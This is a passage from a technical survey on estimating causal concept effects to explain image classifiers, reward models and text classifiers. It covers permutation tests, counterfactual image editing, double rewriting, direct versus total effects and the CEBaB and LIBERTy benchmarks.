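A permutation test checks whether the output follows the order of the edits by shuffling the outputs 10,000 times and recalculating the score after each shuffle. Suppose the outputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which change by 0.10 on average from one to the next. If a shuffle reorders them as 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, the average change rises to 0.23. An orderly trend therefore has an unusually low score compared with its shuffled versions, and the test treats unusually low scores as significant, as well as unusually high ones. Even a tiny trend can be significant if it is orderly,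 and so can the effect of a side change that grows steadily with the guidance strength.

Penzel and Denzler tried the method on three cat-versus-dog classifiers, using a photograph of a dog. One classifier was trained on animals of all colours, and the other two on data in which fur colour almost determined the label.

| Training data | Score for darker fur | Score for darker background | Did darker fur flip the answer? |
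| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Dark dogs and light cats | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes |

All six scores were statistically significant. Fur colour scored at least ten times higher than the background for every classifier, but the fur scores hardly distinguish the biased classifiers from the unbiased one. Test accuracy shows the difference clearly. The classifier trained on dark cats got 94% right on similar photographs but 46% when the colours were reversed, while the unbiased classifier got about 90% right on both.

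Multiplying each score by the 91 steps gives the total movement in the classifier's output, which helps to explain why the scores are so close. The total is about 0.99 or 1.00 for the biased classifiers, which is consistent with a single sweep from one answer to the other. The total for the unbiased classifier is about 0.90, but it predicted "dog" at every step, so its output never crossed 0.5 and must have gone back and forth. The score counts this movement the same as steady movement towards "cat".

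The score also doesn't show which way a concept moves the output. Darker fur made one biased classifier favour "cat" and the other favour "dog", but their scores were nearly identical, at 0.0109 and 0.0110. Finding the direction requires looking at the curve of outputs.

Penzel and Denzler repeated the test on ten dogs with light fur and ten cats with dark fur, averaging the ten curves before calculating the score. The biased classifiers now scored 44% to 89% higher than the unbiased one, perhaps because averaging cancelled some of the fluctuations in the curves. The fur changed colour at different guidance strengths in different photographs.

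The scores depend on the editing model as well as the classifier. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 over 90 steps, so the score, the average change per step, is 0.01. If the researcher adds another 90 steps after the fur is already black, the output stays at 0.9 and the score falls to 0.005. Comparing classifiers on the same edited pictures is safer than comparing one concept with another.

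In an experiment on skin lesions, the scores separated the classifiers much better. Coloured patches often appear beside harmless moles in medical photographs, so a classifier may use them as a shortcut. The researchers blended patches into ten melanoma images, using five different patches for each. A ResNet18 scored 0.00531 when half of the harmless moles in its training data had patches beside them, and 0.00061 when its training data had no patches. For each of the three other types of network, the version trained with patches scored at least 13 times higher than the version trained without them.

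Ignoring the direction of change can be useful when an effect reverses. Penzel and Denzler point out that an age classifier's probability of "old" might rise as someone's hair goes from brown to grey, then fall as it turns white, because some young people dye their hair white. If the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and back to 0.1, comparing only the first and last pictures gives an effect of zero, while the average size of the change shows that hair colour matters. But random variation also raises that average, so it can be positive even when the concept has no effect. Reporting the signed effect as well helps to tell the two cases apart.

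### Reading a zero

An average effect of zero may mean that the classifier ignores the concept, or that effects on different inputs cancel. Suppose adding glasses raises the probability of "old" by 0.2 for every woman and lowers it by 0.2 for every man. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men, the average effect is zero, even though adding glasses changes the probability for everyone.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, address this problem in tabular data by drawing a separate curve for each case instead of one average curve. *RHALE* (2023) also warns against relying on the average alone and measures how far the individual effects spread around it. For edited images, one can report the standard deviation of the individual effects, which is 0.2 in the glasses example. Imperfect edits add to this spread, so it helps to compare it with the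 spread for a concept the classifier ignores.

Two causes can also mask each other's effects. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives the example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so a test that removes one at a time suggests that neither mattered.

A concept's average effect can depend on how common other concepts are in the sample. Suppose a classifier assigns "woman" a probability of 0.9 for anyone with lipstick, long hair or both, and 0.1 for anyone with neither. Removing the lipstick from someone with long hair doesn't change the probability, but removing it from someone with short hair lowers it by 0.8. The average effect of lipstick is then 0.8 times the share of people with short hair, which is 0.04 if 5% of the sample has short hair and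 0.40 if half of it does.

Mueller recommends removing a cause where it is present and adding it where it is absent. Adding and removing lipstick on a single face compare the same two pictures, so the advice works only because it brings in different faces. If people without lipstick more often have short hair, adding lipstick to their photographs will reveal its effect. Removing lipstick and long hair together would also reveal it, but CelebA's 40 labelled concepts already make 780 pairs, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

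Mueller's argument is about components inside a network, such as neurons, rather than concepts in an input. Mueller also acknowledges that nobody had yet found components of large language models that hide each other's effects in quite this way. Usually each component adds something to the output, so its effect is visible. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since reported combinations in which either component is enough to produce the output, typically backup routes for the same function. They also report combinations in which the output needs both components, so removing one when both are present changes the output, but adding one when both are missing does not. They therefore test components by both removing and restoring them.

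Networks often have such backups, partly because some training methods encourage them. *Dropout*, for example, switches off random units during training, so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) therefore warns that a part may play a role even if altering it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), disabling a single unit that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words hardly changed a language model's predictions, because other units carried the same information. The paper recommends removing the information from all these units at once. Similarly, if changing the first name on a CV has no effect, the model may still infer the applicant's gender from the pronouns and the hockey team.

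The results of Bjøru and colleagues suggest that glasses may affect the label when the hair is also grey. Adding glasses alone almost never changed "young" to "old", but adding grey hair did so for 81% of the 43 men who already wore glasses and only 56% of the 476 who didn't. However, men who wear glasses may simply look older to begin with. Adding both glasses and grey hair to the same faces would help to settle the question.

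A zero effect on the output also doesn't show that a concept has no effect inside the network. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who survives by ducking. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so the boulder made the hiker duck but didn't change whether the hiker survived. A concept can likewise change an internal feature that affects the output, while another change offsets that effect.

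### Adding a causal model of the concepts

Changing one concept in the world often changes others, and the causal concept effect leaves those others fixed. The framework that Bjøru and colleagues published in December 2025 adds a causal model of how the named concepts influence each other. In their model for an age classifier, for example, grey hair depends on age and gender. The framework measures the probability of sufficiency:

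$$P\bigl(\hat y_{do(z=z')}=\hat y'\;\big|\;\hat y,\,z\bigr)$$

This is the probability that changing a concept from $z$ to $z'$ would change the classifier's answer from $\hat y$ to $\hat y'$, among inputs that now have $z$ and $\hat y$. The 31.8% for grey hair was one such probability. If "old" counts as 1 and "young" as 0, it equals the causal concept effect on the decision within that group, as long as no other concept changes. Everyone in the group starts as "young", so flips in the other direction cannot cancel the effect. But the figure leaves out people already labelled "old", some of whom might become "young" after the same edit.

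The causal model matters most when the edited concept influences others. Bjøru and colleagues asked whether the classifier would label one young woman old if she were old. When the generator aged her face, the classifier labelled her old only if the generator also added grey hair, glasses or both. The answer depends on how likely she would be to have grey hair or glasses at that age. Their causal model put the probability of an "old" label at 0.121. If they had treated the concepts as independent, ageing her would not have added grey hair or glasses, and the probability would have been zero.

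Among all people labelled young, making the person old changed the label with a probability of 0.972. This resembles Goyal and colleagues' test with the class itself as the concept, and suggests that the generator usually makes people look old enough for the classifier to label them old.

Data and a list of causal links are not enough to determine these probabilities exactly. Age and gender have two values each in the model, which makes four combinations, and a rule for grey hair must say yes or no for each. That allows 16 rules, and the data do not settle how many people follow each one. Bjøru and colleagues chose a plausible mixture, ruling out, for example, people who would have grey hair when young but not when old. They also calculated the range of answers from all mixtures consistent with the data:

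| Edit | Chosen causal model | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the one woman old | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 |
| Making everyone labelled young old | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 |
| Adding makeup to young women labelled unattractive | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 |

The ranges are narrow, but calculating them assumes that the causal links and the edited pictures are correct. A language model helped choose the direction of the links, and some are doubtful, such as one from gender to smiling. The researchers also trained the classifier and the generator on the same photographs, so both may have learned the same misleading correlations. They warn that the range can run from 0 to 1 for rare cases. In such cases, two causal models that fit the data equally well could lead to opposite explanations of the same decision, each with complete certainty.

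## Handling edits that change more than the intended concept

An edit meant to change one concept usually changes others too. Some of these changes are side effects of the model that generates the edit. For example, a language model told to make a film review more positive may also correct its spelling. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) describes how editing a photograph of a woman to make her look older can also make her look like a man, because most of the older people in the training photographs were men.

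Other changes are consequences of the intended concept. People tend to go grey as they age, so an older version of someone may rightly have greyer hair. Accidental changes are errors to remove from the estimate, but a consequence such as grey hair may belong in it, depending on what one wants to know.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses unintended changes in text edits. It studies reward models, which score how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use these scores to train language models. *RATE* estimates the effect of a concept such as length by asking GPT-4o to make each response longer or shorter without changing anything else, then to rewrite the result to reverse the change in length. The estimate is the difference in reward between the two rewrites and doesn't use the original response.

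They show why a second rewrite helps, using a concept that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They scrambled the letters of some words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel, such as one that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When asked to make this review start with a consonant, GPT-4o began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and corrected all the typos without being asked. The second rewrite restored "It was" but not the typos.

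| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Single rewriting compares the original with the first rewrite, and double rewriting compares the two rewrites:

$$\text{single: } -7.6-(-5.6)=-2.0\qquad\qquad \text{double: } -5.6-(-5.6)=0$$

The single rewrite makes an initial vowel look costly, although the typos were responsible.

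Another review, without typos, began "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". GPT-4o changed the opening to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". The original received a reward of −5.2, the first rewrite −5.2 and the second −5.1. Both rewrites contain the off-target change from girlfriend to ex-girlfriend, so it cannot affect the comparison between them. Double rewriting gives an effect of −0.1 for this review. Averaged over the two reviews, the effect of an initial vowel is −1.0 by single rewriting and −0.05 by double rewriting.

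In general, let $R$ be the reward, and let $\text{Re}(y,1)$ and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ be rewrites of response $y$ with and without the concept. The estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta=\begin{cases}R\bigl(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr)-R\bigl(\text{Re}(y,0)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ has the concept}\\[4pt] R\bigl(\text{Re}(y,1)\bigr)-R\bigl(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\bigr) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

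Unlike adjustment, this method doesn't require a list of the concepts that might cause confounding. It is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. DeGrave and colleagues used the same idea with their pictures of skin lesions.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The off-target changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward without interacting with anything else. Write the reward as $A(w,z)+B(\xi)$, where $w$ is the concept, $z$ stands for the features that rewriting never alters, and $\xi$ for those it may alter. If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the altered features after the first and second rewrites of a response that had the concept, the expected difference is

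$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[A(1,z)+B(\xi'')\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[A(0,z)+B(\xi')\bigr]=A(1,z)-A(0,z)$$

The $B$ terms cancel on average because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution. They may not cancel for a single response, since GPT-4o may fix a typo in one rewrite and introduce an odd phrase in the next. An estimate for a single response can therefore be well off, but the error of the average over $n$ responses shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

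The first assumption fails in a simple case. Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on politeness, but long responses get an extra 0.5 points. The rewriter pads the text when making it polite and shortens it when making it rude. The polite rewrite is therefore always longer, and double rewriting gives an estimated effect of 0.5 for politeness when the true effect is zero.

One response that Reber and colleagues print lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" provide. GPT-4o changed this to "unable to" to make the sentiment negative, and the second rewrite undid the change. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and then rose to 0.109. Double rewriting compares the two rewrites and attributes the difference of 0.070 to sentiment, but the negative version is also wrong about the degree, and the reward model may have penalised the mistake.

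The second assumption fails when the intended concept interacts with something else the rewriter changes. Suppose politeness adds 1 point to the score of a correctly spelled response and nothing to that of a misspelled one. If all the original responses are misspelled, politeness has no effect on their scores. But the rewriter corrects the spelling both times, so the two rewrites' scores differ by 1 point, which is the effect of politeness on the corrected responses rather than on the originals.

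Some interaction is hard to avoid when the output is a probability, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 1 much less than one near 0.5. The assumption of no interaction is more plausible for log-odds, or for the unbounded scores of many reward models.

Reber and colleagues describe the two assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can yield a correct estimate. They also suggest checking the rewriter by comparing the rewards of the original responses with those of responses rewritten twice. If the rewriter changed only the sentiment, the two distributions would match. They differed for a collection of chatbot responses, so the rewrites had changed something besides sentiment.

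A second rewrite cannot help when the concept doesn't apply to the text. One response asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were "always the same size" or "perfectly square", a question that is neither positive nor negative. After two rewrites, the response asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words in reviews that began with a vowel. As the share rose, single rewriting and a direct comparison of reviews with and without an initial vowel both gave increasingly negative estimates of the vowel's effect. The estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero. The test suits double rewriting because GPT-4o corrects spelling when rewriting in either direction.

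They also measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier's output, an effect that should be near zero. Starting from a balanced set of about 9,000 film reviews, they changed the mixture in steps until all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The group difference grew as length and sentiment became more correlated. The estimate from single rewriting stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the estimate from double rewriting hardly moved.

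The true effect of helpfulness on a real reward model is unknown, but it should not depend on how the researchers select the responses. They selected 5,148 responses so that helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity. As the correlation grew, the group difference rose again, while both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates. Double rewriting varied less than single rewriting.

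Another way to cancel the effects of rewriting is to rewrite the original in opposite directions and compare the results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, did this with 120 machine-learning papers, which five language models then reviewed. Making the technical language more formal raised the average score by 0.14, but making it plainer also raised it, by 0.03. The difference of 0.11 is a better estimate of the effect of formality than 0.14. Changing how strongly a paper emphasised its evidence had a much larger effect, with more emphasis raising the score by 0.29 and less emphasis lowering it by 0.30.

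Comparing two rewrites with each other also avoids the bias that can arise from comparing a rewrite with an original that scored high or low. Papers that GPT-5 mini had first scored at 8 or more lost 0.76 points on average after GPT-5.5 rewrote them to sound stronger, and 1.24 after it rewrote them to sound weaker. Part of each drop is probably regression to the mean: if a reviewer's scores vary from run to run, papers selected for a high score will tend to score lower next time, even without any edit. This doesn't affect the difference of about 0.47 between the two rewrites, because both received new scores.

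### Do reward models favour long answers?

Many studies have found that reward models prefer longer responses. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewriting than with group comparisons in the models they tested, and they suggest that length bias may be mostly an artefact of confounding in such comparisons. One of these models had been built to correct another's biases, including its preference for length. When measured by double rewriting, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

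Later results suggest that length does matter, though not always in the same direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied double rewriting to four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, modestly above 50%, and the version formatted as a list in 89.5%. These are shares of pairs, so they don't show how much length changed the reward.

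Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one on school mathematics problems. They then replaced the correct answers, averaging 171 words, with verbose versions averaging 477. The change significantly affected all five models. An older model rewarded verbosity, but several newer ones penalised it, and Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove the old bias from the training data overcorrected. They used a single rewrite, so the results may include effects of the rewriting other than verbosity.

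Part of the disagreement may come from the concept itself. A longer answer must contain more information or more padding, and a reward model may score the two differently. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. Extra information is therefore hardly an artifact of the rewriter, and a second rewrite will not cancel it, because it is added and removed along with the length.

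### Direct and total effects

For changes that follow from a concept, one has to choose which of them to count. A small causal graph makes the choice clear. Each arrow points from a cause to something it affects:

$$\text{age}\longrightarrow\text{grey hair}\longrightarrow\text{score}\qquad\qquad \text{age}\longrightarrow\text{score}$$

Age affects the classifier's score through the hair and through the rest of the face. The direct effect is the change in the score when the face ages but the hair stays the same. The indirect effect is the change in the score when the hair ages but the face stays young. The total effect is the change in the score when the face and hair both age.

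The table shows effects in log-odds for two invented classifiers. We assume that ageing would turn hair grey for 60% of the people in the sample.

| The classifier's label | Direct effect of ageing | Effect of grey hair | Total effect of ageing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Old" | +1.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = +2.2 |
| "Distinguished" | −0.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 + 0.6 × 2.0 = +0.7 |

For the first classifier, the total effect is more than twice the direct effect. For the second, the two have opposite signs because an older face lowers the classifier's score for looking distinguished, but on average the grey hair raises it by more. The direct effect measures whether the classifier penalises older faces, while the total effect measures how its scores would shift if the same people were older. The causal concept effect is a direct effect because it holds all other concepts fixed.

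The sums in the table work only if the face and the hair don't interact. They did interact when Bjøru and colleagues edited a photograph of a young woman to make her look older, so a simple sum would not describe that case.

Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which concepts the causal graph includes. In the causal model of Bjøru and colleagues, making someone older also adds wrinkles and bags under the eyes. The graph has no separate variables for these, so their effects count as part of age's direct effect. Adding wrinkles to the graph would make part of that direct effect indirect, even though the classifier would be the same.

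Some image generators include a causal graph and can produce a separate picture for each kind of effect. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) estimates direct, indirect and total effects. It also checks that an edit that changes no concept returns the original picture, and that an edit that changes one produces the requested value. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) regenerates the original picture with all its concepts unchanged, then subtracts this copy from the edited picture. Like double rewriting, this removes changes caused by regeneration alone. Both papers measure effects on the picture, so a researcher still has to run the classifier on the edited pictures.

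### Building edits on a causal model

The idea of combining a causal graph with a generator to explain a classifier goes back at least to Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*. They proposed a prescribed edit instead of a flip search, and their method has four steps:

1. Train a small network for each concept to predict its distribution from its causes in the graph.
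2. Set one concept to a new value. Keep everything that it doesn't affect, and draw new values for everything that it does.
3. Generate a picture with the resulting concepts, starting from the original.
4. Run the classifier, repeat with new draws, and average the outputs.

The average estimates the total effect for one picture. Parafita and Vitrià could not find a generator good enough for the third step, so they looked up the pictures they needed in a collection of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes that contains every combination of object, colour, size and viewpoint.

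Researchers designed a causal graph in which, for example, the brightness of a scene depended on the colours of the floor and the wall, so changing the floor colour also changed the brightness. They then took a scene their classifier had misclassified and generated 100 counterfactuals for each possible value of each concept. Only changing the floor colour corrected the answer. Since changing the brightness by itself did not, the floor's effect can't have come from brightness alone.

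The generators of the time failed for reasons that still matter. One could not start from a given photograph. Two others produced worse pictures as the number of edited concepts grew, which is a problem because a causal edit may have to change many at once. Both also did poorly on rare combinations, much as C-VCE did with beards on women. When used to generate a woman with a moustache, such a generator might add the moustache but also make the face less feminine. The classifier's response to the more masculine face would then count as an effect of the moustache.

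### What images and labels cannot settle

To change hair as ageing would, a generator needs the probability that each person will go grey. Pan and Bareinboim prove that photographs and their labels almost never determine this probability, however many there are and however well the generator reproduces them. In their example, 40% of the old people and 20% of the young people in a dataset have grey hair. If a generator has to make a young man without grey hair look older, these percentages don't determine how likely his hair should be to turn grey.

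| How hair colour might work | Probability that his hair turns grey |
| --- | --- |
| Age has no effect on hair, and the two go together because of a shared cause | 0 |
| Whether someone would be grey when old is independent of whether they would be grey when young | 0.40 |
| Everyone who would be grey when young would also be grey when old | 0.25 |

All three possibilities produce the same photographs and labels. The last figure is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Of every 100 people, 20 would be grey when young and 40 when old. If the 20 stay grey, the other 20 must come from the 80 who would not be grey when young.

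A causal graph in which age affects hair, and the two have no shared cause, rules out the first row. It doesn't determine which of the other two is correct, which is why Pan and Bareinboim's second result is that even the correct graph is not enough. The same counting gives the upper limit. If all 20 people who are grey when young lost their grey hair when old, 40 of the other 80 would turn grey, or 50%. The probability for this man therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.50.

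The problem is less serious for averages over everyone. Under the graph, making the whole population old instead of young raises the share with grey hair from 20% to 40%, whichever individuals change. If grey hair adds 2.0 to a classifier's log-odds and doesn't interact with anything, it contributes 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 to the average total effect. Among young people without grey hair, the average contribution could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0, depending on whose hair changes. Estimating a direct effect doesn't require knowing this, because the hair is held fixed, but the generator still has to produce an old face with young hair.

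Unlabelled features cause the same difficulty. If half of the young people and half of the old people in a dataset smile, the data would look the same whether ageing left everyone's expression unchanged or made every smiling person stop and every unsmiling person start.

Pan and Bareinboim's solution constrains only the features that the user lists, such as age and gender. The generator must keep the probabilities of these features within the range that the data and the graph allow, but other features can change in any way. This is reasonable for someone who wants a picture of an older man and doesn't mind if his hair changes. It is less helpful for explaining a classifier, because the list would have to include every feature the classifier uses, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

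### Adding a concept and removing it

The effect of a concept can also depend on which inputs one edits. Statisticians distinguish the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), here the average over inputs that already have the concept, from the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU), over inputs that don't. To estimate the first, one removes the concept where it is present, and to estimate the second, one adds it where it is absent. The overall average effect weights them by the numbers of inputs, $n_1$ with the concept and $n_0$ without it:

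$$\text{ATE}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_0}\,\text{ATT}+\frac{n_0}{n_1+n_0}\,\text{ATU}$$

Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for an apology in a response that refuses a request, and subtracts 1 point for an apology in a response that answers one. Of 100 responses, 20 contain an apology, and 18 of those are refusals. Of the other 80, 8 are refusals.

$$\text{ATT}=\frac{18\times 2-2\times 1}{20}=1.7\qquad \text{ATU}=\frac{8\times 2-72\times 1}{80}=-0.7$$

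The overall average is 0.2 × 1.7 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.22. A developer who wants to delete the existing apologies should use the first figure rather than this average, since it predicts a loss of 1.7 points per response. One who wants to add an apology to every response that lacks one should use the second figure.

Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially for real reward models, and see no general reason to expect them to agree. They compare this difference with human preferences, which are often asymmetric too.

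Double rewriting also matters when explanations are tested by both adding and removing a behaviour, because the side effects of a single rewrite can make one test easier to pass than the other. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests proposed explanations of a reward model by adding a behaviour to the lower-reward response and removing it from the higher-reward one. With one of the paper's trained explainers, 65% of the additions raised the reward, 59% of the removals lowered it, and 48% of the explanations passed both tests. The gap between additions and removals might reflect a real difference between the two groups of responses, or it might come from side effects of the rewriting. Each test compares a rewrite with an original, so if the rewriter also improves the spelling or formatting, additions will succeed more often and removals less often.

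The average also depends on the text that surrounds the concept. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) studies how texts affect readers, but its definitions also apply to models. Humorous film scripts, for example, tend to be more optimistic than others, so isolating the effect of humour requires averaging over the same surrounding text with and without it. That text can come from the whole collection or only from the humorous scripts. Using only the humorous scripts is safer when some kinds of script almost never contain jokes, because the effect for those kinds would be estimated from very few examples.

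## Comparing estimates with known effects and screening language models for biases

Researchers who rewrite a text to measure a concept's effect seldom have a known value to check their estimate against. Goyal and colleagues could recolour their bars exactly, but nobody can edit what a restaurant review says about the service as precisely. Two benchmarks provide reference values for such effects in text. One uses edited versions written by people, and the other uses texts that researchers generated from a causal model whose equations they had written.

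### Restaurant reviews edited by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite each of 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable so that a single aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" earns four stars, and changing "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" lowers the rating to two. Five workers checked each of the 15,089 texts in the full collection, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

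The difference between a model's outputs on the two versions is the individual effect for that review. The table compares the average effects on human ratings with those on ratings by a BERT model trained on similar reviews.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Effect on human ratings, in stars | Effect on BERT's ratings, in stars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
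| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The order is the same, but BERT gave service nearly half as much weight again as people did.

To test an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues compared its estimate for each review with the reference effect. The model outputs five probabilities, one for each star rating, so both the estimate and the reference are lists of five differences. They measured the distance between the lists by direction alone, by overall size alone, and by both together.

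They tested six established methods, including TCAV and the plain group difference, against a naive matching baseline. To estimate the effect of better service in the lobster review, the baseline picks another real review that praises the food, decor and service and doesn't mention noise, then subtracts the model's output for the original from its output for that review. This baseline did best overall, and only two of the six methods also reached the top on any measure. The comparison slightly favored the baseline, which used predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV and some other methods weren't even given the direction in which the aspect had changed.

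Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, then tried rewriting on the same benchmark, telling ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and hold the confounding ones fixed. They also developed a better matching method by training a network to place each review close to ChatGPT's correct rewrites of it and far from rewrites that change the wrong aspect. Once the network is trained, matching needs no new rewrites and can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating them.

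The errors below are averages over 24 changes, five models and the three distances.

| Source of the counterfactual | Error with one counterfactual | Error with ten, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5, a small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trained matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Naive matching | 0.58 | 0.49 |
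| A random review with the target value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting roughly halved the error of naive matching. But the best rewriter was trained on human edits from the same collection, and the reference answers also came from human edits. Its low error might therefore partly reflect its ability to edit reviews the way crowdworkers do.

### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid human edits by writing the causal model first and generating the texts from it. In their CV-screening dataset, for example, education $E$ and work experience $W$ follow these equations, with the results limited to the permitted values:

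$$E=\operatorname{round}\bigl(0.4\,(R+A+G)+\varepsilon_E\bigr),\qquad W=\operatorname{round}\bigl(0.5\,A+0.3\,E+\varepsilon_W\bigr)$$

$R$, $A$ and $G$ are numerical codes for race, age group and gender, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. For example, a white woman ($R=2$, $G=0$) in the middle age group ($A=1$) might have noise of 0.2 for education and 0.5 for experience. Her education is then 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 = 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Her experience is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.3, which also rounds to 1, meaning 6 to 10 years.

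To find her counterfactual as a man, we keep the noise and set $G$ to 1. Education becomes 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Experience becomes 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, or 11 to 25 years. The equations and the recorded noise determine how this applicant's degree would change, whereas photographs and labels could not determine how one person's hair would change with age.

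GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from each set of values, at temperature zero. Both versions use the same invented persona and the same outline, taken from a real text. Toker and colleagues built three datasets this way, with texts averaging 310 to 350 words.

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs for testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
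| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | A job applicant's personal statement | Three levels of quality | 998 |

The causal links need not hold for real nurses or applicants. The benchmark measures effects on a model's predictions, and those effects are real even if the texts don't describe the world accurately.

The reference answers are still flawed because details that the equations don't specify can change when GPT-4o writes the second text from scratch. In one published pair, the applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, and the new statement adds that she has led teams. The benchmark counts any effect of that addition as an effect of her background. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the data, which makes the reference answers exact by definition, but they call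 them "silver" rather than "gold" because the texts are synthetic. When 13 people checked a sample, they found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall and 85% in the CVs.

### Getting the size right and getting the order right

LIBERTy has two scores. Error distance averages the three distances from CEBaB. Order-faithfulness measures whether a method ranks changes correctly, a requirement that Gat and colleagues proposed. For one text and two possible changes, it checks whether the method and the reference agree on which change has the larger effect on each predicted class, and it averages the results over texts and pairs of changes. The effects keep their signs, so a change that lowers a probability by 0.3 ranks below one that does nothing.

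An invented example shows how the scores can disagree. The numbers are changes in the probability of a "recommended" label.

| Change | True effect | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher degree | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| More experience | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Different gender | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Average error | | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

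An auditor could use Method A to decide which concept to examine first, but its figures are twice as large as they should be. Method B gives usable figures but ranks the top two concepts in the wrong order. Scoring the order separately also allows the comparison to include methods whose importance scores have no natural unit, for which an error in percentage points would be meaningless.

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. Three were smaller models trained on the generated texts, and the others were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, used without training. These are the averages for explanations of single predictions:

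| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching on a fine-tuned model's representations | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Naive matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on an untuned model's representations | 0.51 | 0.64 |
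| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (disease dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method fine-tunes a small network, DeBERTa, to predict the label. It then finds the three texts with the new concept value whose representations in that network are closest to the original's, and averages the effects from them. Toker and colleagues attribute the method's success to fine-tuning, which teaches the network which similarities matter for the task. Part of the success may also come from the network's resemblance to one of the models under study, another fine-tuned DeBERTa. The method's error was 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

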